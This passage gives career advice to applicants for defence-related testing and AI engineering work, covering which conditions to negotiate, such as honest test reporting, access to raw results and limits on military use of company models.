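Some conditions are still worth raising before accepting an offer. They are most likely to succeed if they concern the applicant's own work rather than what commanders do with it. A good manager should welcome an applicant who says "I won't sign a report that leaves out failed tests", because that is a professional standard. But a manager could not honestly agree to "I'll test this system only if you never use it in Iran", which would give the applicant a say over operations. An applicant can also ask for a written description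 of the duties, access to the raw test results and a way to record disagreement in the final report. The manager's answers may be more useful than the promises, since an applicant can learn a good deal about the job from whether the manager knows who is allowed to change a test result.

People who keep another employer can often get firmer terms. A university or nonprofit can lend someone to a federal agency under a written agreement that sets out their duties, and either side can end the arrangement early. That person has a job to return to, so a threat to leave is more believable. An engineer at an AI company can ask to stay off military projects, and someone with rare skills may get this in writing. But the Pentagon may still use a general model the engineer works on, so the engineer would also need to know what limits the company has put in its contract with the Pentagon and whether anyone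 at the company can tell when the military breaks them.
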